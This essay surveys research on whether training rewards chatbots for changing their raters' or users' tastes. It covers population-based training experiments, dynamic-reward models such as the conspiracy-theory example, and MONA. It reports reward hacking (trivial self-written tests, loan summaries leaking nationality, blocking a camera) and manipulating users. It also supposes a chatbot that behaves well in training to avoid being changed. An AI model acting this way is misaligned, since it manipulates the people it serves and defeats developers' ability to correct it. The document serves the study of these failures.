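For a given taste t, the style x that maximises approval minus the penalty is x = 0.8t + 0.2. After each release, taste moves halfway towards the new style. Raters initially prefer plain paragraphs, so t starts at 0.

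| Generation | Taste before release | Style | Taste after release | Approval in training if b = 0.5 | Approval in training if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.352 | 0.271 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The gap between taste and 1 shrinks by a tenth with each generation, so after seven generations taste has moved more than halfway to 1. By the end, raters who used to prefer plain paragraphs prefer the chatbot's default formatting, even though each update only moved the style closer to what current raters wanted, within the limits of the penalty.

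The value of b has no effect on this path because, within a generation, b × t is the same for every style the chatbot might use. It drops out of the comparison, as the shared rise of 0.3 did in the GRPO example. If b is negative, each generation of training makes the next generation of raters harder to please, and the updates do nothing to prevent this.

The long-run optimum does depend on b. If the developer kept one style in use until taste had fully caught up with it, t would equal x, and the score would be

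b × x − 0.25(x − 1)²

This is highest at x = 1 + 2b. With b = 0.5, the optimum is 2, twice the default amount of formatting, because creating generous raters increases reward. With b = −0.5, the optimum is 0, where raters started, because reward is higher if training does not create critical raters. Ordinary training settles where x and t both equal 1. At that point, the direct term is zero and the long-run taste term is b.

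Reaching the optimum of 2 would lower approval at first. If a developer released that style immediately, raters who still wanted plain paragraphs would give it an approval of −4, compared with −0.04 for the ordinary method. Its approval would overtake the ordinary method's only in the third generation. Training on a score that covered a single generation would therefore never reward it.

Taste moves steadily towards the chatbot's style in exactly the same way whether b = 0.5 or b = −0.5, but approval rises in every generation in the first case and falls in the second. Training is therefore not rewarding the chatbot for changing people, though someone who saw only the first case might well suspect that it was. Unrewarded drift can be large and have a definite direction, but it does not depend on which tastes are easier to please.

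### What gives unrewarded drift its direction

In the illustration, the penalty determines the direction in which style and taste move. Without it, the best style for raters with a taste of 0 would be 0, so the chatbot would match them exactly and neither style nor taste would change.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general result of this kind. He assumes that the outcome a model predicts has one component that the model influences and another, the stable signal, that it does not. For a video platform the outcome might be watch time and the stable signal the quality of the video. Predictions affect watch time because the platform displays promising videos more prominently. In the simplest version, retraining follows the rule

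next prediction = α × stable signal + β × current prediction

where α and β are now the strengths of the stable signal and of the model's own influence. If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to a multiple of the stable signal. With a strong enough penalty on large predictions, or with rescaling after every round, the result also holds when the model's influence is much stronger. Hardt's example is a platform where display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality.

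The illustration follows the same rule. Taste after each release is 0.9 times the old taste plus 0.1 times the default style, so the default style is the stable signal. That style is a habit the chatbot had before anyone rated it, whereas the stable signal in Hardt's result for a platform is quality, which may make that result sound reassuring. The same mathematics applies to both, and it involves no reward for steering.

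Hardt's theorem is about the direction of the predictions, not their size. It guarantees that the ranking of the alternatives stays the same only if the model's influence is equally strong for all of them. When the influence varies, the stable prediction for each item is its stable signal divided by 1 − β, where β is the strength of the model's influence on that item. If two items both had a signal of 1, the prediction would end up at 1 for an item with no influence from the model and at 5 for an item with a β of 0.8. If raters' taste works in a similar way, retraining could favour whichever styles people most readily learn to like, even though it takes no account of which tastes would make them rate more generously.

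The model that retraining settles on is also a poor guide to what the training rewarded. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse a model that predicts a number and affects the numbers it will see next. If it affects only their average, the stable model is also the optimal one, so a developer could reach the optimum without rewarding the model for its influence. If a larger prediction also spreads the numbers out, the two differ, because the optimal model makes smaller predictions, which keep the numbers closer together. For one choice of values, the stable model's loss is twice the optimal model's. But Kabra and Patel show that a penalty of the right strength can make ordinary retraining converge to the optimum here too. The developer sets this penalty in advance from knowledge of how the data respond, and no update includes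 the model's effect on the data.

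## Experiments in which an outer training loop rewarded changing the data

In principle, an outer loop can reward effects on future data that gradient updates don't reward. Krueger and colleagues used three small simulations to test whether this happens in practice. In each, they compared learners trained normally with learners that also had an outer loop, and measured the performance of both in the same way. They had first described the problem in a 2019 workshop paper with Shane Legg, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

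Two of the simulations are "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of a single function. A learner fails a test if it raises its score by changing its own data. The tasks are kept extremely simple so that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. Several learners train in parallel, and after a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, PBT does three things:

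1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters).

With 20 learners, population-based training (PBT) replaces the worst four with copies of better ones at each selection step. It copies parameters as well as hyperparameters. Many other outer loops choose only hyperparameters, so they can influence what a model learns only indirectly. If a learner's parameters happen to shift the data in its favour, PBT can copy them to other learners many times in a single training run.

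### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both numbers are random with an average of zero, so the best prediction of each for the current step is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number on the previous step, the first number is exactly 0. Otherwise, the first number has a variance of σ².

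Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 for the second number adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on that step. Over many steps, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 1 + σ² per step, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 has an error of about 1.25. Changing the data therefore lowers the long-run error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the error falls from 2 to about 1.25.

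Learners that used only gradient updates passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT) and scored each learner by its error on the last step of the interval, large populations often failed. Both setups used the same loss function and the same kind of update inside each learner.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The second test uses reinforcement learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

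| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point immediately and subtracts a full point at the next step, so a learner that always defects gets −½ per step and one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner does not get its previous move as input, and its policy is a single number that sets how often it defects.

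If the learner cooperates with probability p, its long-run average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises by ½ for each unit of p. That ½ is the sum of a direct effect of −½ and an effect of +1 through the next step. The effect through the next step is the equivalent of the taste term for a chatbot. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. They set the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, to zero. The updates therefore included only the direct effect, and the learner should have learned to defect.

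The test treats cooperation as a failure, even though cooperation earns more, because it checks whether a learner responds to a benefit that its training was supposed to ignore. For a chatbot, the equivalent of cooperating would be giving an answer that gets less approval now but makes raters easier to please later.

Almost all the ordinary learners defected as intended. Learners with PBT often cooperated, especially when the intervals were short and the populations large. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that cooperates a lot, and short intervals give PBT more opportunities to copy it. They also varied how much reward a learner immediately lost by cooperating, including cases where it lost nothing or gained, to help distinguish a real tendency to give up reward now for more later from chance.

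### How the outer loop found a benefit that the updates missed

An outer loop that evaluates a learner after 100 steps can favor early moves that raise the learner's later rewards. This may explain cooperation at long intervals, but PBT also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, when no later reward could have influenced which learners it selected.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT was also responding to a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is higher. PBT compares learners with different histories and doesn't separate the effect of the current move from that of the last one.

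The paper illustrates this with five learners, where PBT runs after every step and its copying is the only training. All five cooperate until learner 1 defects. PBT copies a learner's policy but not its last move, so a new defector can still benefit from the earlier cooperation.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What PBT then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
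| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Has no better policy to copy |

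Krueger and colleagues describe only the first two steps and then write that the cycle repeats. With their payoffs, however, both defectors score −½ at step 3, and cooperation soon takes over again. Wherever defection spreads, it wins for one step, then does worse because of the earlier defection. PBT ends up favouring cooperation even though it never uses more than one step's reward.

Two further experiments tested whether each mechanism could work alone. In one, an outer loop that also used REINFORCE replaced PBT and adjusted the learner's parameters to increase its total reward over the whole interval. The learner cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer scoring window caused the cooperation.

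The other experiment used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. This learner picked at random one time in ten, and its discount factor was again zero. If its previous moves had been half cooperation and half defection, it would have estimated a reward of 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so it would have defected. But a learner that mostly cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous move, so its estimate for cooperating stays close to 0. When it tries defecting, it first earns ½ and may switch to defecting. A few more defections at −½ each then lower its estimate for defecting, and it goes back to cooperating.

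In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time, and its estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, the effect appeared in only ten. It also required Krueger and colleagues to start the learner with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with its "last move" set to cooperation. Without this help, the learner always learned to defect. Once established, the cooperation was still present after 50,000 steps, although they did not prove that it would last for ever. So a method that gives no explicit weight to the future can sometimes act as if it did, but these runs don't show how often this would happen in other settings.

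The correlation mechanism could matter for chatbots because it doesn't require a developer to score models over a long period. Suppose two chatbots have each served a separate group of users for a year, and one has made its users easier to please. A developer who compares them using a single day's ratings will favour that one, because its users' ratings that day reflect a year of its influence.

### A simulated news service

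The third simulation is closer to the case of human raters. It has ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network with one layer of 100 units predicts what the user will click. The service chooses the top article at random according to the predicted probabilities, so articles that the network expects people to click appear there more often. The choice then has two effects on users of that kind:

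- Their loyalty changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, so kinds of user who like what they see return more often. This is covariate shift.
- Their interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales their interests to keep the overall size constant. This is concept shift.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the service. Every copy started with the same users, who then changed separately in each one. Every ten steps, population-based training (PBT) compared how accurately the learners predicted clicks and replaced the worst with copies of the best. It did not alter any hyperparameters, so any effect of PBT came from copying alone. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

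Population-based training (PBT) made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one kind of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

The faster drift with PBT could have been a side effect of better predictions rather than something PBT rewarded. A more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, which increases their loyalty in this simulation and so changes the audience. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners that had reached the same accuracy. Those with PBT had changed their users less than the others had when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

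This comparison is better evidence, but accuracy still depends partly on drift, because clicks are easier to predict once the audience consists of one kind of user with narrow interests. The PBT learners also reached any given accuracy earlier, when their users had had less time to change, which may be why they showed less drift at low accuracies. A cleaner experiment would keep PBT's copying but score every learner on users whom no recommender had influenced. If the extra drift disappeared, that would be strong evidence that PBT had been rewarding it.

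The results also depended on the kinds of user being about equally common at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that when interests change too quickly, the prediction task changes too much for the outer loop to exploit the shift. The simulation is therefore more informative about services that gain and lose users quickly but change their interests slowly than about services that change interests quickly.

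### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they swap copies at every step. If there are more learners than steps between PBT's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison. Any delayed reward from a learner's action therefore goes to a different learner.

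The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma show why this works. Without swapping, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 per step while they earn −½, so PBT copies it. With swapping, the cooperator always arrives where a defector has just been and earns −1, while the defector that takes its place earns ½. Cooperation now helps a rival, which puts the cooperator at a disadvantage because PBT compares learners with their rivals.

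In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. It also kept Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. It was less effective with small populations and short intervals. With an interval of one step, a population of ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in the news simulation. It made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed under PBT, and it mainly made learning harder without PBT. The 20 audiences had developed in different directions, so a prediction that was right for one could be wrong for the next. Context swapping needs environments similar enough for the same behaviour to work in all of them, but drift can make them too different.

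*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a different remedy on the same recommender, again with PBT every ten steps. It left the learners in place and changed their objective to exclude any gain that came through users' preferences. This removed the incentive to manipulate those preferences, but the experiment also showed that removing an incentive does not guarantee safety if the environment is unstable.

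### Similar outer loops for language models

No published study appears to have repeated these tests with language models. Several projects have used parts of the same setup, but none combines repeated copying of parameters with scores from people the models have influenced.

The closest experiment is by Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), who applied a form of population-based training (PBT) to groups of eight language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They note that such methods have seen little use in post-training. The models solved puzzles, answered questions and used software tools. Their results were compared periodically, and any model that was too far behind received the parameters of a stronger one. The researchers made replacement rarer than in standard PBT, because copying too often makes the models too similar.

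The population solved 77.6% of a collection of logic puzzles on average when the initial settings were carefully chosen, compared with 75.4% for eight models trained separately. With poor initial settings, the figures were 76.4% and 40.9%. The population still solved 70.1% with copying alone and no changes to the settings during training. An outer loop can therefore have a large effect on what a set of language models learns to do.

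But Xu and colleagues scored the models on a fixed set of tasks with answers that a program could check. A model's answer to one puzzle did not make the next one easier, so there was no shift in the data for PBT to reward. There was also no such shift to reward in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, where Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) merged and slightly altered the parameters of language models and kept the models that did best on existing datasets.

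*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the theory of performative prediction to study data that react to a model over repeated rounds of RLHF. In this formulation, the policy's responses change, but the theory does not require any change in what people like.

Other outer loops do involve people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a public chatbot whose developers test every model update on randomly chosen users and measure how much those users engage with it. This is much closer to the situation of human raters, but the developers are looking for more engaging models, and measuring engagement does not show whether a model increased it by changing users or by suiting them as they already were.

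*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reviews laboratory evidence that users adapt to language models, changing how they write prompts to get better results and becoming less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. These effects can change a model's score in a live trial but not in a test on a fixed list of prompts. An experiment in the style of Krueger and colleagues would need to run both kinds of outer loop on the same models and compare how much the users changed.

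### How far the results apply to human raters

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reward changing the data even when every update inside it optimizes only immediate reward. Artificial environments are enough to show that this is possible. A developer therefore cannot rule out that a whole training process rewards influencing raters just because no individual gradient update does.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be with people. Krueger and colleagues programmed the users in the news simulation to become more interested in whatever they saw, so they assumed that recommenders change their users. They found that PBT increased the change, by an amount that depends on rates they chose. In the unit tests, the reward for changing the data was also large and came at the next step. Human taste probably changes more slowly, and raters often disagree, so an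 outer loop would have a weak signal.

The learners were also tiny. The one in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, so it could do little except cooperate or defect. A chatbot has many other ways to improve its score, and most of them are probably easier than changing what people like. The 60% threshold in the news simulation gives some reason to expect stronger effects from better learners, but that evidence comes from comparing networks of the same small size in one invented environment.

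The experiments also allow far more rounds of selection than chatbot development does. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, the recommender trained for 2,000 steps with PBT every ten steps, which allows about 200 rounds of copying. A company that released a new chatbot every two months would take more than 30 years to do as many. A single choice between two chatbots can still reward one for having changed its raters. But with few candidates and few rounds, a developer is unlikely to find a behaviour that changes raters unless some of the candidates already have it.

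Finally, each learner in these experiments had its own environment and kept the benefits of whatever it did there. Chatbots often share their raters, so when one chatbot changes the raters' taste, its rivals can benefit too. Sharing raters is therefore similar to context swapping, although nobody arranged it for that purpose, and it should weaken the reward for changing people. It weakens the reward less when a developer assigns each candidate its own group of users and keeps the pairing long enough for the users' taste to change.

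## What short-sighted objectives rule out and what they leave open

Developers have rarely used population-based training in the last stages of building a chatbot. Without such an outer loop, nothing seems to reward a model for changing its raters' taste. A change in taste helps the model only later, when the same people judge other answers, and a myopic objective gives no credit for anything after the current step or episode. Any change the model causes would therefore be a side effect.

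In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to later rewards. If such an agent had learned to imitate a person, it would never imitate badly today to make the job easier tomorrow. By the same logic, such a chatbot would never give an answer that raters dislike in order to make them easier to please next year.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this with causal influence diagrams. In the diagram for an ordinary reinforcement learner, paths run from each action through every later state to every later reward, and all those rewards count towards the learner's score. The learner therefore has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. If only the current step's reward counts, the action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to the score, so the learner has an incentive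 to control only the current state and reward.

The theorem rules out a reward for changing raters' taste only if the taste changes after the model has received its reward and the reward includes no forecast of what happens later. Even then, the theorem covers only what training rewards, and a model might develop goals involving its future raters for some other reason.

### When taste changes inside the episode

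The argument works well for InstructGPT, where each episode is a single response and the reward model is frozen. But an episode can also be a whole conversation, which may be long enough to change someone's mind.

In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the reward for a given action in a given situation never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

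- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible cognitive states of the person, c, which cover anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the system's possible actions, a
- the probability of each next pair (s′, c′), given the current s, c and a
- a separate reward function, R_c, for each cognitive state.

The system's action affects the person's next cognitive state, so the system can change the person who judges it. The same person may then rate the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which ratings count. One option is to add up the ratings the person gives at each step, each based on their cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use it.

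In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such theories and rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Suppose he always rates doing nothing at 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps then earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The total is −100 if one step counts, 0 if two count and 100 if three count. Real-time reward therefore favours converting Bob whenever the horizon (the number of steps that count) is longer than two.

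With a horizon of one step, the best action is to leave the original Bob alone but to keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. A system with a one-step objective does not start the change, but it caters to the new taste once something else has produced it. Each new chatbot in the earlier illustration adapted to its raters' liking for bullet points in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back to the first state. If the long-run average rating per step can be higher after the change than the best average without it, changing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the ratings lost in making the change are fixed and the gain grows with every further step. In the earlier table of prose and bullets, bullets won 10 fewer comparisons than prose in the first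 100 and 15 more in the next 100. If that gain is spread evenly, prose still leads by 82.5 wins to 80 after 150 comparisons, and bullets overtake it after about 167.

Long episodes can also reward a system for making a person rate everything more generously, an effect that cancels out in comparisons between single answers. In another of their examples, a person prefers the system to do nothing, both before and after being influenced. Before any influence, the person rates doing nothing at 5 and an attempt at influence at 0. Afterwards, the ratings are 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

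Suppose a developer used GRPO to compare whole conversations and scored each one by the sum of its user's ratings. A conversation that made its user rate more generously early on would score higher than the others. Subtracting the group mean would not remove this advantage, because the users in the other conversations had not become more generous.

Shortening the horizon is an imperfect remedy. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so it can be the best choice at a horizon of one step and a poor choice at longer ones. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might make it worthwhile to get viewers addicted, which takes more time. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing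 nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who checked horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

Even a single response may change a rater's mind before they judge it, since raters usually judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF to an objective under which the person, in their final state, judges everything that came before. Under that objective, converting Bob is rewarded even at a horizon of one, because he is already a believer when he gives the rating. They suggest that flattery and an authoritative tone may succeed with annotators in this way.

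But this rewards only persuasion that works while a rater is comparing two answers. The reward doesn't depend on whether the new taste lasts until the rater judges another model. Any lasting change is therefore a side effect, though quite possibly a large one.

A model gets no reward for changing a person's taste if the new taste never affects the score, however long the episode is. For example, a developer could train a chatbot on long simulated conversations and score every turn with a reward model fitted beforehand to the person's initial preferences. The chatbot would gain nothing by making the person easier to please, but it may still change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the highest-scoring plan is to encourage him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would rate further encouragement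 at −10 per step, but the score still depends on his original preferences.

### One-step rewards that look ahead

A reward given immediately can also be based on predictions about the distant future. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of reasons why short-sighted training might produce long-sighted models, includes an argument of this kind by the researcher Richard Ngo. In his example, a model adds features to a company's software, and a programmer scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The model could score well by predicting how many users the company would gain if it released the feature. Training would then produce a model that aims at long-term growth, even though every episode ended with the programmer's score.

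The same could happen with taste. Suppose a company's guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that will make readers more discerning. The chatbot would learn to write answers that raters expect to have this effect, so it might well aim to change readers' taste, and training would have rewarded that aim. But the reward would come from the raters' forecast, so it would be the same even if readers became less discerning. The second of the four conditions, that the changed taste raises a score, would therefore be false.

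The condition can be met if the developer keeps correcting the forecast against what actually happened. Many recommender systems predict a long-term result, such as how long a user will keep watching, and show the item with the highest prediction. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system picks the largest number. But Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictor is repeatedly retrained on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system eventually makes the same choices as one trained with full reinforcement learning.

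Bob's case shows how this can happen. Suppose the system predicts the sum of his next three ratings and at first does nothing except run a few random trials.

1. Showing the original Bob a conspiracy theory earns −100, followed by two zeros. Showing one to a Bob who already believes earns +100. After retraining, the system leaves the first Bob alone and shows conspiracy theories to the second.
2. A random trial on the original Bob now has a different result, because the system follows it with two more conspiracy theories. The total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
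3. After the next retraining, the system converts every Bob it meets.

All four conditions hold here. The retraining in the earlier theory left out the benefit of changing people because its score covered only the current data. This score also includes what the same person does later, as would a reward for users returning. On real platforms, however, predictions are noisy and users also change for other reasons. Many platforms also deliberately vary what they show. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

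### Foresight that never checks its results

Farquhar and colleagues see foresight in the reward as a way to make models safer. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step separately on

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Approval must not depend on what the step actually led to. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, describes this as optimizing actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

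The method targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which a model gets undeserved reward through a plan that needs at least two steps. Changing raters' taste now to score better with them later is one such plan.

In the experiment closest to a model changing its own raters, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also influenced how the model wrote them. It learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, measured reward was lower and the code did better on the thorough tests, although both methods used the same rewards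 for each step. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected how it learned.

The same model also had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone. For example, the summary for a Welsh teacher called her job generally stable, and the one for an otherwise identical English teacher added that someone should check her employment history. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

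This protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The summaries began to signal nationality through their tone again, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. A chatbot developer can likewise ask raters whether an answer is likely to do people good without bringing later taste into the score. But if the developer followed those people for a month and rewarded the answer for their later satisfaction, later taste would become part of the score.

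Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent could cheat by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing in both, which earned the reward twice. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which it did well without cheating.

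MONA also depends on what the overseer values. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the highest total reward obtainable from the next state onwards, one-step training finds the same policy as perfect long-horizon training. They use this to show that MONA need not limit what a model can achieve, but it also means that one-step training can reward any long-term plan if the overseer's approval includes the plan's benefits. An overseer who judged the first conspiracy theory by adding Bob's next two ratings would give it −100 + 200 = 100 and approve, while one who went by what Bob wants today would refuse.

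Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about single-step reward hacking, such as sycophancy. The model still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current step. MONA may also rule out good plans that people don't understand, such as the move that baffled top Go players when the program AlphaGo made it against Lee Sedol in 2016. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA.

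The MONA paper does not claim that its method makes multi-step hacks impossible, because the first step of a hack may earn a high reward on its own. For example, a style that raters like today might also make them easier to please next year.

### Long-term aims that no reward favours

A model might also care about its future raters even though training never rewarded it for affecting them. Alignment researchers call it a failure of inner alignment when all reward stops at the end of the episode and the model still pursues results beyond it. Training has then only failed to prevent a long-term aim. Researchers distinguish this from a failure of outer alignment, where the developer rewards the wrong thing, as when the outer loop in population-based training selects learners for gains that cross episodes. Only a failure of outer alignment involves optimization pressure on raters' taste.

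*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways a model could come to have long-term aims. Two are outer loops and rewards based on predicted consequences. The other four don't require any reward for later results. The post illustrates them with a model that is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

One of these routes is imitation, since a language model asked how a particular entrepreneur would run a business may take on that person's long-term plans. Another is simplicity. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a simpler goal than the same goal with a deadline of 11:59 tonight, and both lead to the same behaviour today, so they earn the same daily reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that goals reaching beyond the episode become more likely when developers train models to pursue long-term goals, either in long episodes or in short ones designed to encourage long-term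 planning. If he is right, approval based on foresight might encourage such goals even while it removes the reward for multi-step hacks.

The usual reply is that training will remove a long-term aim if acting on it lowers reward now. *Non-myopia stories* describes another route to long-term behaviour that illustrates this. Today's stamp collector might reason that yesterday's was very similar, so if it gives up a few stamps to help tomorrow's collector, yesterday's probably did the same for it. This reasoning is sound under some theories of rational choice. But every stamp the collector gives up lowers today's reward, so training makes the behaviour less common. Similarly, a chatbot that gave unpopular answers to shape future taste would lose comparisons, and training would make such answers rarer.

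This is a good reply when the sacrifice is large enough to show up in the ratings. It hardly applies to influence that requires no sacrifice. Suppose two answers would please raters equally today, but one also moves their taste towards bullet points. The ratings wouldn't favour either answer, so a model that cared about future raters could always choose the one that shifts their taste without losing any approval. Training also can't correct a model after release if the developer no longer updates it. And the Q-learners that kept cooperating with themselves show that some algorithms can preserve a habit even when it lowers their immediate reward.

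In the last route, a long-term aim raises reward immediately. Suppose a chatbot has acquired a liking for bullet points, but its raters want prose. If it cares only about the current episode, it will write bullet points and training will change it. If it also cares about later episodes, it might write prose during training to avoid being changed, then return to bullet points after release. The second version earns more approval, so training could favour its long-term aim. Training could instead make the chatbot want whatever its raters want, but *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this might require a larger change to the model.

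Even then, the updates would favour the long-term aim because it leads to prose that current raters like, whether or not anyone's taste changes. They would not be rewarding the chatbot for changing raters. If the chatbot later tried to make people fond of bullet points, its influence would be deliberate but still a side effect of training.

If a model in an experiment acts to affect its own later training, that would show that it can plan beyond the current episode, but not that anything rewarded it for doing so. To find out, an experimenter could train two sets of copies of the model and count the later effects towards the score in only one set. If the behaviour became equally common in both sets, a reward for those effects could not explain it.

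## Continual training on feedback from users who come back

The chatbot that gave people a taste for bullet points was not rewarded for it, because its training ended before anyone's taste changed. But some companies now keep training a model while the public uses it. Many of the people who rate the model this week also used it last week, so any effect it had on them soon shows up in its training data.

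A developer has less control over users than over hired annotators. It can limit how much of a model's output annotators see and replace them if their taste shifts, but users see as much as they like, and unhappy users may leave and stop rating. Users also reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages to the model, and may then rate its answers. By contrast, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

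### Why frequent updates are not enough

Suppose a chatbot can answer in a plain or a warm style. Users slightly prefer plain answers, but after a month of warm ones they grow fond of the chatbot and click thumbs-up more often, whatever the style. These invented figures give the number of thumbs-up clicks per 100 answers:

| What the user is used to | Plain answers today | Warm answers today |
|---|---|---|
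| Plain answers | 60 | 50 |
| Warm answers | 80 | 70 |

Plain answers get ten more clicks than warm answers in both rows. If training credits each click to the answer that received it, and compares the two styles for the same kind of user, it will favour plain answers, whether the company updates the model every year or every hour. Warm answers increase clicks in the long run by moving people to the lower row, but the extra clicks are credited to later answers.

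Frequent updates make a model follow its users' taste more closely. If people came to prefer warm answers for reasons unrelated to the model, a model with hourly updates would adopt them much sooner than one with yearly updates. But adapting quickly to a change is different from being rewarded for causing it. In the prisoner's dilemma test, ordinary learners faced the consequences of their own last move at every step, and almost all still learned to defect.

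The coding company Cursor has published a formula that shows what such an update leaves out. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the direction of each update as

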